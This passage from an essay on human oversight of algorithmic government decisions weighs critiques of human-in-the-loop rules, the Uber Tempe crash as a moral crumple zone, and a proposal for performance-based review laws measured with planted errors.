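4. The requirement nonetheless makes a flawed system look safe, so governments adopt systems that they should have rejected.
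5. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to oversee it, while the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility.

Green concludes that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence, and the agency should need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm.

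The second step has good support if "reliably" means catching nearly every error. Oversight that falls short of that standard can still be useful, since a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong flags and rarely rejects a right one prevents many wrong letters. The third step is too sweeping if it covers every improvement, because better evidence and changes in procedure have helped in some experiments.

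The fourth step needs political evidence that agencies would have rejected these systems without the promise of human review, and experiments on reviewers cannot supply it. Michigan ran MiDAS for almost two years with no staff decision in most fraud findings, so at least one agency went ahead without that promise. Green is still right to demand evidence beforehand, because an agency that cites its reviewers as a reason to trust a system should know how well they review.

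### Other reasons to keep a person involved

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree with much of this criticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person, as if each would make up for the other's faults, but the combination has problems of its own.

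But correcting errors is only one of nine roles they identify. A person can also keep a service running when software fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the claimant with respect, answer for the result, or slow the process down. Some roles, such as the "warm body" role, which preserves a human job, have little to do with the quality of the decision.

A reviewer with a low catch rate may still be worth keeping for other reasons. A caseworker, for example, can listen to a claimant and explain the decision even if she catches only a fifth of the model's errors. But that work does not fulfil a law's promise of protection from errors. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state which role the person should fill and to regulate the human and the machine as one system. They draw on lessons from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

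Johann Laux, who also helped develop the distinction between gates and switches, offers a different reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long faced the same problem with officials, and they address it with institutional safeguards rather than relying on better people. Laux draws six principles from that experience: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that includes the courts, and transparency.

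In the benefits office, a caseworker might have to write down why she confirmed a flag, and serve on the review queue for a fixed term. Two people might decide the most serious cases, and an outside body could hear appeals. No single reviewer would then have to be reliable, which answers Green's second step in principle. Laux's principles still need testing. Collective decisions can backfire if each person relies on the other, and reviewers can start giving standard phrases as their written reasons.

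Laux and Green both want institutions to check the overseers, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Laux asks how to improve human oversight, while Green wants proof that it works before an agency relies on it.

### Blame for the last person in the chain

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem in Green's fifth step in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident absorbs the blame despite having limited control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

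In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

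The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to address their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed. A rule that only requires someone in the driver's seat does nothing to prevent this and makes it easy to blame that person. The AI Act at least places its oversight duties on suppliers and the organizations that use their systems, though an employer could still discipline the reviewer.

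### A duty to show that the review works

A performance-based law would make the organization responsible for the results of its review. It could require a benefits office to:

- measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate on every route, using random audits and planted errors;
- keep the residual error rate below a limit that reflects the harm to claimants;
- give caseworkers as much time per file as they had when the office measured those rates;
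- show that they can refuse a flag without being penalized, and that they do refuse wrong ones;
- stop sending letters automatically or in bulk if the review falls below the standard.

If caseworkers never refuse a flag, it is hard to tell whether they have the power to refuse one. The regulator should check whether they refuse wrong flags much more often than right ones. A quota for refusals would be a poor solution, because a caseworker who had to refuse 2% of flags could simply reject every fiftieth.

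A minimum catch rate would not be enough either. Suppose one office has software that is wrong 10% of the time and a caseworker who catches 90% of the errors, while another has software that is wrong 1% of the time and a caseworker who catches half. If neither caseworker rejects correct flags, the first office makes wrong decisions in 1% of cases and the second in 0.5%. Under a law that required an 80% catch rate, the first office would pass and the second would fail, even though claimants are less likely to get a wrong decision from the second.

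Testing caseworkers with planted errors takes a lot of staff time, which is a serious objection, particularly for small offices. To show with the usual statistical confidence that a caseworker catches more than 80% of planted errors, she would have to find at least 87 out of 100. If her true catch rate were 85%, she would pass only about a third of the time. She would almost certainly pass with 1,000 planted errors, but reviewing those files at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Ten caseworkers could share the test, though their average might then hide one who catches very few errors. A regulator could reserve the larger tests for decisions that can lead to someone losing their home or liberty.

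Organizations may also game the measurements. An office could plant obvious errors, warn staff when a test is coming, or move difficult cases onto a route that nobody audits. An outside body could make this harder by choosing the errors and sampling every route without notice. A presence rule is even easier to game, because one click can satisfy it. But under a performance rule, a good score on a bad test would create the same false assurance about a faulty system that Green fears from a human signature. Offices should therefore have to publish their test methods along with their scores.
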